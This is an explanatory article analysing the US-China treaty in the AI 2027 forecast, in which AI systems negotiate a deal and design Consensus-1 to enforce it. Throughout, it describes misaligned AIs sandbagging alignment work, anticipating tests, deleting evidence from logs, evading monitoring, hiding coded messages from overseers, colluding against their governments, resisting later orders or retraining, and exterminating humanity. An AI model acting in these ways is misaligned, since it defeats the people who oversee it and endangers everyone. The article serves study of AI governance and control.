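# AI 2027's US-China treaty negotiated and enforced by AI systems

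## The AI 2027 scenario and the treaty in each ending

*AI 2027* is a forecast of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop over a few years, written as a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. The story has two endings, and both include a treaty between the United States and China. American and Chinese AI systems negotiate the treaty and together design a new AI to enforce it. The new AI kills humanity in one ending, while in the other humans survive in a world that the United States dominates.

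Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Larsen ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that advised American policymakers, and Dean was a student at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material as a story. The team worked forward from the present one period at a time, and several times discarded the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

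The AI Futures Project presents AI 2027 as a forecast, calling it "not a recommendation or exhortation" on the web version and giving predictive accuracy as the goal. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending in which humanity dies, because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, and based the other ending on the answer. They say this hopeful ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and they do not endorse many of the decisions in it. They do recommend a "verified slowdown" agreed between governments, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

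The AI 2027 team accepts that such a detailed forecast is very unlikely to come true in full. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. He thinks a specific hypothesis is worth having even if it is unlikely. Both treaties also come after October 2027, in the least certain part of the story. AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026. By October 2027 it relies on guesses about the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

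### The story up to October 2027

The fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent lead the race. OpenBrain stands for whichever American company is ahead, and DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart. Each wants AI that can do AI research, because automating its research would let it improve its AI faster than its rivals. China's main handicap is a shortage of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI. By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's supply, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies. The Chinese government compensates by pooling its companies' research around DeepCent. In February 2027 it also steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. That summer American diplomats sketch an AI arms control treaty, but the US government prefers to extend its lead, and China's diplomatic approaches fail. By September OpenBrain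 has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, and DeepCent is two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend. OpenBrain tries to train its AIs to follow a "Spec", a written document of goals and rules. But the training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. As a result, Agent-4 wants to push research forward and treats everything else as a constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's staff see only indirect signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about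 these findings to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending.

### The race ending

Agent-4 stays in use and designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027, with DeepCent three months behind, China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears the United States will soon be able to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most of the American public wants talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he rejects the offer. A month later Agent-5 reaches superintelligence, which AI 2027 defines as being much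 better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The AIs reach an agreement with each other well before the two countries do. In early 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Their goals differ somewhat, so they are not natural allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries arm rapidly, with their AIs in charge of much of the work, until the 2029 treaty ends the arms race.

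On paper, the treaty is a peace agreement in which both countries promise to stop the arms buildup and use AI for everyone's benefit. Its central clause, which the AIs propose, is that each country will replace its own AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe that this successor will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two countries' AIs jointly design Consensus-1 and the hardware it runs on. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces all the chips that ran Agent-5, and China does much the same.

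The compromise is genuine, but it is between the two AIs, which wanted to avoid fighting each other. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both and has no rival left. It delays its attack to gather more power and make success more certain. For some months, people enjoy cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a generous basic income while robot factories spread across the planet. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

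### The slowdown ending

After the opposite vote, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and questions the copies separately, and they contradict one another. The company concludes that Agent-4 has been hiding research that humans could have used to align it, and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it has to reason in plain English, so staff can see what it is planning and learn where its training went wrong. By January 2028, they have used those lessons to build Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-4, which is superintelligent, follows in April 2028. The public has no direct control over this AI, which the AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario describes as aligned to senior OpenBrain and government officials.

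OpenBrain loses its lead because of this caution, and by December 2027 the two sides' AIs are about equally capable. The President has meanwhile used emergency powers to shut down the advanced projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has half of the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent. China expects to fall hopelessly behind. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one.

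Diplomats discuss a pause in AI development, a single joint research project and an international regulator. They have some tools for verifying that each side is keeping an agreement, and their engineers think these would work. The governments are not convinced, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do nothing. This is a commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from a deal but cannot make it because neither can be sure the other will keep it. In February 2028 Safer-3 sets out the American options again, including a compromise that would lower the risk of war, but the President chooses to race.

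Humans pass up several chances of an agreement before a summit in June 2028, where AIs steer the negotiations on both sides. Safer-4 advises some of the American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, but the Chinese suspect a trick.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It admits, in terms it could deny if China found out, that it cares nothing for China, and asks what it would get for betraying the country. DeepCent-2 wants resources for endless research, and Safer-4 wants a future in space for Americans and their allies. They divide the resources of space roughly according to strength, in a process closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to haggling. Safer-4 gets most of them because its country is stronger. DeepCent-2 gets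 the rest and leaves Earth largely to Safer-4. It also accepts a few percent more in exchange for letting Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

The two AIs then write what the story calls a decoy treaty, a public peace agreement that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Enforcing it also secures the secret bargain. Consensus-1 is again the enforcer, but its first duty here is to enforce the terms the two AIs agreed on, whereas in the race ending it is meant to care about both countries. That duty takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain it. Consensus-1 will run on treaty-compliant chips, which are tamper-evident and can run no other AI. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty, while Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account of the whole conversation.

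Chip factories begin converting in August 2028. Each country replaces its chips in step with the other, so that neither gains by backing out halfway, and by October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. Tension falls, the arms buildup slows, and the Vice President wins the November election because of the peace. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. Similar events take place elsewhere, and countries join a world government called the United Nations, which the United States controls.

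### The two treaties compared

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2029 | July 2028, with chip replacement from August |
| AIs that made it | Agent-5 (US) and DeepCent-2 (China) | Safer-4 (US) and DeepCent-2 (China) |
| Which were aligned | Neither | Safer-4 only |
| What the US government heard | Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish | The full bargain, including the secret part |
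| What the Chinese government heard | The same as the US government | Only the public peace treaty |
| What humans got | A short period of plenty, then death in mid-2030 | Survival and prosperity under American control; China's government falls around 2030 |

Both endings of AI 2027 include the treaty, and it takes much the same form in each, with a jointly designed AI, new hardware and a monitored exchange of chips. The AI Futures Project's short summary may give the impression that the treaty belongs only to the slowdown ending, since it mentions the bargain with China's AI there but leaves Consensus-1 out of the race ending. The outcomes differ greatly, mainly because one of the two negotiating AIs is aligned in the slowdown ending and neither is in the race ending.

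The treaty does not stop AI development in either ending. The governments could have agreed to a pause in November 2027 in the race ending and in December 2027 in the slowdown ending, but they did not. The treaty they sign later ends or slows the arms buildup and changes which AI runs on their chips. In the race ending, robot factories multiply after the treaty. In the slowdown ending, growth in robots and new technology continues, and by 2029 Americans are taking advice from an "ever-evolving" AI called Safer-∞. AI 2027 does not explain how Safer-∞ fits with a treaty under which America was to replace its old AIs with Consensus-1.

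Survival in the slowdown ending is also a more limited success than the table suggests, because the Oversight Committee still controls the AIs. AI 2027 considers it plausible that the committee gives up this power, but also that it keeps it permanently. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power and the other ending as human extinction.

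### When the authors expected this to happen

The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board. The AI Futures Project clarified this in a note added to the website in November 2025, which described their medians at publication, the dates by which they put the chance at 50%, as "somewhat longer". The median can fall after the most likely year if much of the probability is spread over many later years. In the story, an AI that can do all the work of the best human coder arrives in March 2027, while Lifland's median for this was 2030. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

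Their estimates have since moved both later and earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dates from 10 November 2026 and gives much shorter timelines. It starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's rate of AI progress was about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which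 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the scenario, it arrives in August 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so it bears on how soon governments might face the choices in the story but is no evidence that they would end up with a treaty like either of these. The scenario also needs a Chinese AI strong enough to bargain with, and the evidence on that is mixed. In their August review, the forecasters found that the Chinese government's big push, which the story places in mid-2026, had not yet happened. They also found that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American leaders, close to the six months in the story. In *AI 2027*, that gap shrinks to two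 months by August 2027, after China has stolen Agent-2 and pooled its research.

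## Could a jointly designed AI bind two rival states?

AI 2027 offers Consensus-1 as an answer to the old political science question of why rival states fail to reach agreements that would leave both better off. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon found only two reasons rational leaders might miss it. They may have private information about their strength and resolve that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they may face a commitment problem.

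A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this reasoning to AI with the example of a state that has an 80% chance of winning a war. Suppose the dispute is over something worth 100 and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 70 from a war and the weaker state 10. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

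The settlement fails if the balance of power is about to change. If the stronger state's chance of winning will soon rise to 99%, it will be able to demand everything, because by then the weaker state would lose more by fighting than by giving in. The weaker state therefore can't trust the stronger state's promise to respect today's division, and may choose to fight now, while a war is still worth 10 to it. In the story, China is in this position in December 2027, when it considers war. According to the LessWrong post, there is a significant risk of such a war before one state develops superintelligence.

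Powell (2006) argued that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems too. That would include superintelligence, which may look like a prize that two states cannot share. The AIs in AI 2027 have no trouble dividing up space, but they need a way to make the division last.

"Superintelligence-enabled coordination technology", a note to the AI 2027 scenario, describes a jointly designed AI that replaces the two countries' own AIs and either pursues a compromise between their interests or always obeys the treaty. Neither side has to trust the other, because neither keeps an AI that would help it cheat. The argument depends on four claims: designers can make an AI follow a treaty, each side can confirm that the other is replacing its chips, backing out halfway is too dangerous, and hidden datacentres matter little.

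### Making an AI follow a treaty

AI 2027 accepts that nobody can align an AI to a treaty today. It predicts that this will be easy once developers know how to align a superintelligence, since a method that works for a Spec should also work for a treaty.

That assumes a solution to alignment, the hardest problem in the story. In each ending, at least one of the AIs that design Consensus-1 is misaligned. A misaligned AI could still be good at aligning other AIs. Agent-4 mostly works out how to interpret neural networks, and in the race ending it builds a successor that is loyal to it. The two AIs may well be able to give Consensus-1 whatever goals they choose, but this would only allow the AIs to bind each other. The governments have to trust the AIs' claim that those goals match the text of the treaty, and in the race ending the goals do not match it.

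Someone also has to decide what a treaty means in cases its drafters did not foresee. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* examines this problem for a more modest design, in which each state keeps its own AI agents, which obey its orders unless doing so would breach the treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its plan might violate and weigh the plausible readings of them. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would refuse to act if the risk of a breach was too high.

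The article's evidence on AI's legal skills is mixed. AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock court for international law, received average to superior scores, but the judges found their substantive analysis deficient. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested AI models on customary international law, and the models described the correct method but did not use it. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but greater skill would not settle who has the authority to choose between two reasonable readings of the treaty. AI 2027 mentions no arbitration body, and in the slowdown ending Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order, so the governments could not overrule it.

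*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a partial answer. It suggests that an AI could discuss a wide range of difficult cases with the parties until it understood what they wanted, so both sides could object to a bad interpretation before signing. When a new dispute arose, the institution could start several fresh copies of this AI, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their judgments. This would make the rulings more consistent.

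*Treaty-Following AI* raises another worry, that states will suspect bias in an AI built by a rival's government or companies. Joint design helps with this, but it helps less if a government distrusts its own AI.

### Checking that the chips have changed

Consensus-1 can bind a country only if it runs on that country's chips. AI 2027 calls this part of the plan "tricky" because each side has to monitor the other's chip replacement programme. In the slowdown ending, the two countries use standard international monitoring to do this.

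Inspectors could count chips but would find it much harder to establish what the chips do. A tamper-evident chip shows whether someone has interfered with it since it was made, but not whether the original design contains a backdoor. By April 2028, OpenBrain's researchers can no longer keep up with their AIs' work, and the AIs have written most of the tests and safety arguments the researchers rely on.

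The story includes a failed check of this kind a month before the treaty. The Americans offer China tests that Safer-4 designed to find out whether DeepCent-2 is misaligned. The Chinese have older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at the Chinese datacentres, and the discussion ends without a resolution.

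AI 2027 has the superintelligences design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. Each can inspect the other's work and has good reason to look for tricks. This protects the AIs from each other, but they could still keep a secret from a government if both wanted to. In the slowdown ending, the United States has an aligned AI that tells it what the design really does, while China has no AI to do this.

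A separate AI 2027 note on verification describes sealed boxes that would hold each chip and check that it follows the rules. The AIs in the story seem confident that this could work if each country helped design the other's boxes and supervised their installation, but their confidence would reassure only a government that already trusted them.

### Backing out halfway

A country might sign the treaty and then change its mind while the chips are being replaced. AI 2027 argues that this would be extremely risky. A country that defects when 30% of the chips have been replaced would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that now enforces the treaty, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

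A simple calculation, which does not appear in AI 2027, illustrates how much this depends on the two sides being equal. It assumes that power is proportional to compute. If each side starts with 1 unit, a side that defects after 30% of its compute has been converted controls 0.7 units and faces 1.3, its own converted 0.3 plus its rival's 1. When the sides start equal, the defector is therefore the weaker party from the moment the exchange begins.

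In the story, however, OpenBrain has five units of compute for every one that DeepCent has. If the United States defected when both sides had replaced 30% of their chips, it would control 3.5 units and face 2.5, including 1.5 from its own converted chips. It would have the stronger force until both sides had replaced 40%.

| Share of chips replaced | Either side defects, with equal compute | US defects, with five times China's compute | China defects, with a fifth of US compute |
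|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 against 1 | 5 against 1 | 1 against 5 |
| 30% | 0.7 against 1.3 | 3.5 against 2.5 | 0.7 against 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 against 1.4 | 3 against 3 | 0.6 against 5.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 against 1.5 | 2.5 against 3.5 | 0.5 against 5.5 |

More generally, a side with *a* units against its rival's *b* loses its advantage when the share replaced reaches (*a* − *b*)/2*a*, which is less than half however large the lead. This fits AI 2027's claim that the treaty becomes secure once a supermajority of chips on both sides enforces it. But the new chips are only a "significant minority" in October 2028, so China may have little protection during the first few months.

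AI 2027 partly answers this objection by suggesting that both countries can replace their most important chips first. If the first 20% of chips accounted for 40% of each country's power, the United States would lose its advantage once those chips had been replaced. Until then, it could still back out from a position of strength. It might not want to, since a war at 3.5 against 2.5 would be dangerous and Safer-4 has already secured most of space without one.

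The converted chips also need electricity, so a government that still controlled its power supply might switch them off instead of fighting them. In the race ending, Agent-5 decides against an early coup partly because humans could probably "pull the plug". If the United States could switch off its converted chips, it would have 3.5 units against China's 1 at the 30% stage, and it would stay ahead until it had replaced 80% of its chips. If the two sides had started equal, the defector would be weaker at the 30% stage even after switching off its converted chips, at 0.7 against 1. AI 2027's argument is therefore much stronger for two equal powers than for the United States and China as it depicts them.

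### Hidden datacentres

AI 2027 acknowledges that both countries could easily hide some datacentres. It expects the treaty to survive because, once most of a country's infrastructure runs on the new chips, that infrastructure would be tasked with finding and exposing the hidden sites. Its note on verification adds that AI research depends on compute, so a small secret site could not compete with the large monitored ones. A cluster with 5% of the previous compute would do research only about 5% as fast.

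That figure comes from their discussion of a moratorium in which both countries turn off their chips. They concede that, in the long run, a moratorium would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. Consensus-1 would be better because the declared datacentres would keep working and could stay ahead of hidden ones. But the same percentage would represent different amounts of compute in the two countries. A hidden 5% of OpenBrain's compute would equal a quarter of all of DeepCent's.

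A hidden AI might be dangerous even without winning a research race. In February 2028, Safer-3 can already plan the release of an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Where attack is easier than defence, a small site could do enormous damage before Consensus-1 found it.

Preventing this could mean watching people as well as datacentres. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant AI institution would have the resources to do so. They note that in 2022 renting eight advanced chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. As prices fell, assigning an AI to watch each person would take only a small fraction of the economy's capacity. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough if the institution controlled access to powerful weapons and prevented unauthorised space travel. Finding hidden sites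 therefore looks feasible, but the people being watched might not have agreed to the surveillance.

### The year before the chips are ready

AI 2027 moves quickly from the treaty's signing to the arrival of the new chips. Steven Veld describes this period in more detail in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project. In it, an aligned American AI called Elara-3 bargains with two misaligned AIs, China's Deep-2 and a version of Agent-4 that has escaped from OpenBrain. As in AI 2027, the AIs agree to create Consensus-1, and governments sign the public treaty at the end of 2027.

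The AIs estimate that making enough treaty-compliant chips will take nearly a year, because the boom in robot factories has not really begun. Until then, governments rely on crude measures that inspectors can check in person. The governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train AI on them. Intelligence agencies have to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total. The United States also uses mass surveillance to make sure that Agent-4 is not stockpiling biological weapons.

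AI companies ration access and temporarily withdraw their most expensive models, and the economy is in disarray. Countries then fit large datacentres with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm nobody is training AI, so the datacentres can gradually reopen. The first new chips arrive by the spring of 2028. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI progress replaces the ban.

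The shutdown addresses one weakness in the original treaty by stopping either side from racing ahead while the factories make the chips. But it makes hidden datacentres more important. An undeclared 5% would be half as large as the 10% or so still running openly, and its owners would not have cut its cables. A government could also turn its idle chips back on much faster than anyone could build new ones. Veld thinks the deal could plausibly hold or plausibly collapse into a world war. He wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

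The division of space is also less favourable to humans than in AI 2027. Deep-2 gets 50% and Agent-4 gets 25%, which leaves 25% for the United States and its allies, even though they would probably win a war. Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. The same result follows from Fearon's reasoning. If the harm from war to the stronger state in the earlier example were 60 instead of 10, that state would do better to accept any share above 20 than to fight. An AI that cares about human lives can therefore get worse terms than its strength would suggest.

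Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many countries, and found problems with both. He doesn't know whether he returned to the idea because of something real about the situation or because he lacked imagination. He took the idea from AI 2027, and two of its authors helped him choose the events, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that rival AIs would settle on such a treaty.

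### How long the treaty could last

About 18 months before AI 2027 appeared, Finnveden and colleagues proposed a similar solution to commitment problems. They suggested that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems that embodied a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Their main claim is that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years.

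An institution can store its goals as digital data, with copies in many places. If it compares the copies and follows the majority, the chance that random damage will change the result falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The institution also has to keep its AIs' goals from changing as they learn. It could restart them from earlier versions, have those versions check the more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote. If it also had unrivalled economic and military power, nobody on Earth could overthrow it. The authors are fairly confident about storage and military dominance, but less sure that the AIs' goals can be kept stable, because they cannot rule out every way those goals might drift.

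*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes easier conditions than those in AI 2027. It requires AI only about as capable as humans, and it assumes a dominant institution that could take its time over alignment because it could ban competing systems. In AI 2027, Agent-5 or Safer-4 has to align a superintelligence while two heavily armed countries are still rivals. The paper therefore gives good reason to think Consensus-1 would last if it began with the right goals, but much less reason to think it would begin with them.

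A permanent treaty would make peace more secure, but any mistakes in it would also be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, although they see a case for making some things permanent, such as basic human rights. They favour institutions that resist change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

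AI 2027's slowdown ending describes no way for the two governments to amend the treaty that Consensus-1 enforces. Allowing amendments need not weaken the commitment. A treaty that either government could change alone would bind neither, but requiring both to agree to any change would still protect each from the other. That protection would disappear if one side could replace the other's government, as happens to China in the story around 2030.

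Finnveden and colleagues also point out that an institution could be designed to last a few decades at first and then be extended gradually, so its founders would not have to decide everything at the start. An early treaty could ban attacks and postpone dividing up space until people had time to think about it. DeepCent-2 would probably refuse, since a guaranteed share of space is its main reason for making the deal.

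## Would the AI negotiators serve their governments?

DeepCent-2 aims to secure a share of space for itself, yet it advises China in the talks. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and may have different goals. Governments can limit the damage a disloyal ambassador does by comparing the ambassador's reports with those of other officials, or by replacing or prosecuting the ambassador. These checks work badly on DeepCent-2 because it understands the terms better than any official and helps run the systems that would have to check it.

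### The test of DeepCent-2

China has reason to worry about its AI months before the summit. In January 2028, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned too. It cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for an alignment method that is quick and barely reduces performance. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a field so unsettled that hundreds of experts in each country claim to have such a method. The Chinese government picks one that convinces everyone present, although DeepCent has less expertise than OpenBrain had the previous August. By June, DeepCent-2 is advising the government and working with the military, and it has produced a great deal of evidence that it can be trusted.

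At the summit, the Americans say they can prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gives them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. Even a government with doubts about its AI could reasonably refuse, because anyone who has the weights can copy the model, which is how China got Agent-2 after stealing its weights. The Americans then offer the tests designed by Safer-4. China runs them itself, and DeepCent-2 passes.

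The two delegations agree on the test result but disagree about who controlled the test. How much the pass should reassure China depends on whether DeepCent-2 could interfere. Suppose China initially thinks its AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned AI would always pass. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned AIs, a pass should lower the chance of misalignment to about 9%. If interference means they catch only 10%, a pass should lower it only to about 47%.

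OpenBrain was in a better position when it caught Agent-4, because it could question isolated copies from successive weeks about their past research and compare their answers. China could try the same with old copies of DeepCent-2, but it would need computers whose security DeepCent-2 had never handled and investigators who did not depend on DeepCent-2's advice.

Even full access to an AI's records might not show whether it serves its government. In Veld's later scenario for the AI Futures Project, the US government obtains the complete memories and logs of Agent-4 and its aligned rival, Elara-3, and has isolated copies of the two test each other for a week. Elara-3 correctly becomes confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's record. The human scientists find the results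 ambiguous and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, which is enough for the White House to shut it down. In China, an AI that is secretly Agent-4's partner steers the experts towards the explanation that the Americans shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve their ambitions.

A capable AI can also prepare for tests it expects. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain will run an experiment adding noise to its copies, so it does badly on some ordinary tasks to keep its poor alignment work from standing out. The ploy fails because Agent-4 guesses wrong about which tasks the researchers will use for comparison.

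### Who knows about the secret bargain

DeepCent-2 takes care that its confession to Safer-4 cannot be used against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that it might put euphemisms and coded phrases in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand and humans would not. American officials therefore have only Safer-4's word that DeepCent-2 confessed. That would probably not convince the Chinese government that DeepCent-2 is betraying it, because the two governments distrust each other and China does not trust Safer-4.

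AI 2027 considers whether a lie detector could solve this problem. By mid-2028, AIs might be able to build excellent lie detectors for humans, and American leaders could use one to show Beijing that they were telling the truth about DeepCent-2. But China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs could build one that made honest Americans look like liars. A detector that no AI from either country had touched might work, but people would have to build it without the AIs, which are their best engineers. Politicians might not want it anyway, since it would also make it harder for them to lie.

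The White House also has less reason to warn Beijing about China's AI once the bargain is made. At the summit in June, the United States would benefit if China replaced a dangerous AI. In July, that AI offers the United States most of the resources in space and help overthrowing the Chinese government. If Beijing believed a warning, the United States would risk losing both.

The American public hears only about the peace treaty. By then, the version of Safer-4 released in May already has secret instructions to make the public feel better about AI. When voters ask in September who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions the Oversight Committee without giving details. He wins in November largely because of the treaty, though voters have never seen its most important terms.

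Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account, but the White House could not have detected a false one. OpenBrain's alignment team knows when it builds Safer-4 that if the AI is misaligned, they will find out too late. AIs wrote most of the safety case, the argument that the system is safe to use. In the race ending, Agent-5's safety case correctly shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors, but not whether it is loyal to the people relying on it.

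The American government is therefore no better than the Chinese at judging whether a superintelligent negotiator is loyal. Its advantage comes from work that OpenBrain did several months earlier, when people could still read Safer-1's reasoning. That work produced Safer-2, which could then check Safer-3, and each later model could check the next. If the scenario is right, a government has to establish whether its negotiator is loyal before the negotiator becomes superintelligent.

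### Why two AIs might prefer a bargain to a war

In both endings, AIs with different goals reach an agreement that their governments could not. AI 2027 says that in the race ending, the AIs did not want to fight each other. It adds that Agent-5 has a reason to be patient, because it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach by starting to colonise space a few years late, while a rash move might let humans stop it for good.

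Caution of this kind favours a bargain, but the size of the prize can work against one. Suppose the resources of space are worth 100 and each AI cares only about how much it can expect to get. The American AI puts its chance of winning a war at 80% and the Chinese AI puts its own at 25%, so they disagree slightly. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, they expect 72 and 22.5 from fighting, which add up to 94.5, so some ways of dividing the 100 would give both more than they expect from war. If war would destroy only a hundredth, they expect 79.2 and 24.75, which add up to nearly 104, so no division of the 100 could give both as much as they expect from war.

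A war on Earth would do very little damage to the rest of the solar system, let alone other stars. An AI that cared mainly about space might regard even a terrible war as a minor loss, so a small disagreement about who would win could prevent a deal. Superintelligences might estimate each other's strength more accurately than governments do, but each would still have a reason to exaggerate its own, which is one of Fearon's two causes of war.

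The threat humans pose to the AIs makes a bargain more likely. In the race ending, people still have nuclear weapons and could probably switch Agent-5 off in its first months. If war carried a 10% chance that humans would regain control and neither AI would win, that would lower the expected value of fighting as much as destroying a tenth of the prize. An AI might also prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble if the first half of space mattered more to it than the second. DeepCent-2 shows little sign of this, since its goal is to keep accumulating power and compute forever. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 also has a motive to protect the people who would die in a war.

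The AIs, then, could plausibly bargain with each other, though their intelligence alone doesn't imply that they would. A bargain between them also wouldn't necessarily bring peace for anyone else. In the scenario, after Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other in early 2028, they persuade both countries' armed forces to begin an enormous arms buildup. A government might hope that a rival's AI would expose any tricks its own AI was playing, but it would lose that protection if the two AIs were working together.

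The AIs might not even need a treaty to make a deal with each other. In Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 secretly helps China steal its weights, and DeepCent's AI evades the company's monitoring to talk to it. The two then combine in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent's operations so that neither can abandon the other. The Chinese government does not know about the agreement.

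### Aligned with whom?

*AI 2027* calls an AI aligned if it has the goals its developers intended, so an aligned AI can still help to plan the overthrow of a treaty partner. By late 2027, these goals depend on the Oversight Committee, a group of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The Spec gives priority to orders approved by the full committee, then to those of individual project leaders, then to everyone else's. All the members can read the records of how the others use the most powerful models, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest, but neither the records nor the ranking of orders protects people outside the committee.

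Safer-4 may go beyond what even the committee wants. It tells DeepCent-2 that its American masters are not yet ambitious enough to realise their destiny, but that one day it will help them fill the universe with colonies, so it is bargaining for an aim they have not adopted. A good lawyer might also secure a right before the client had thought of using it, but the client can usually change the contract later. Consensus-1 will put this agreement above any future order.

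The White House hears the whole bargain before the two countries accept the treaty, so it could refuse. By then, though, it is choosing between a finished deal and a dangerous arms race. AI 2027 does not describe the committee setting limits on what Safer-4 could offer or voting on whether to overthrow the Chinese government.

The plan is a serious breach of faith, even if some readers think the bloodless coup and the elections that follow justify it. The United States signs a peace agreement while its AI keeps the option of removing the other government, and Safer-4 helps write the public treaty that hides this. OpenBrain's early training was meant to produce honest AI, but Safer-4 is at most honest with the people it works for.

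The same skills would be dangerous in the United States. AI 2027 points out in a note that the committee could ask Safer-∞ for a non-violent way to keep power permanently, and compares this with the bloodless coup in China. In another note, it proposes training AIs to follow the rule of law and testing military systems to make sure they would not assist a coup. Safer-4 would need a rule that forbids coups in America but permits them in China, and it would have to apply that rule against the people who give it orders.

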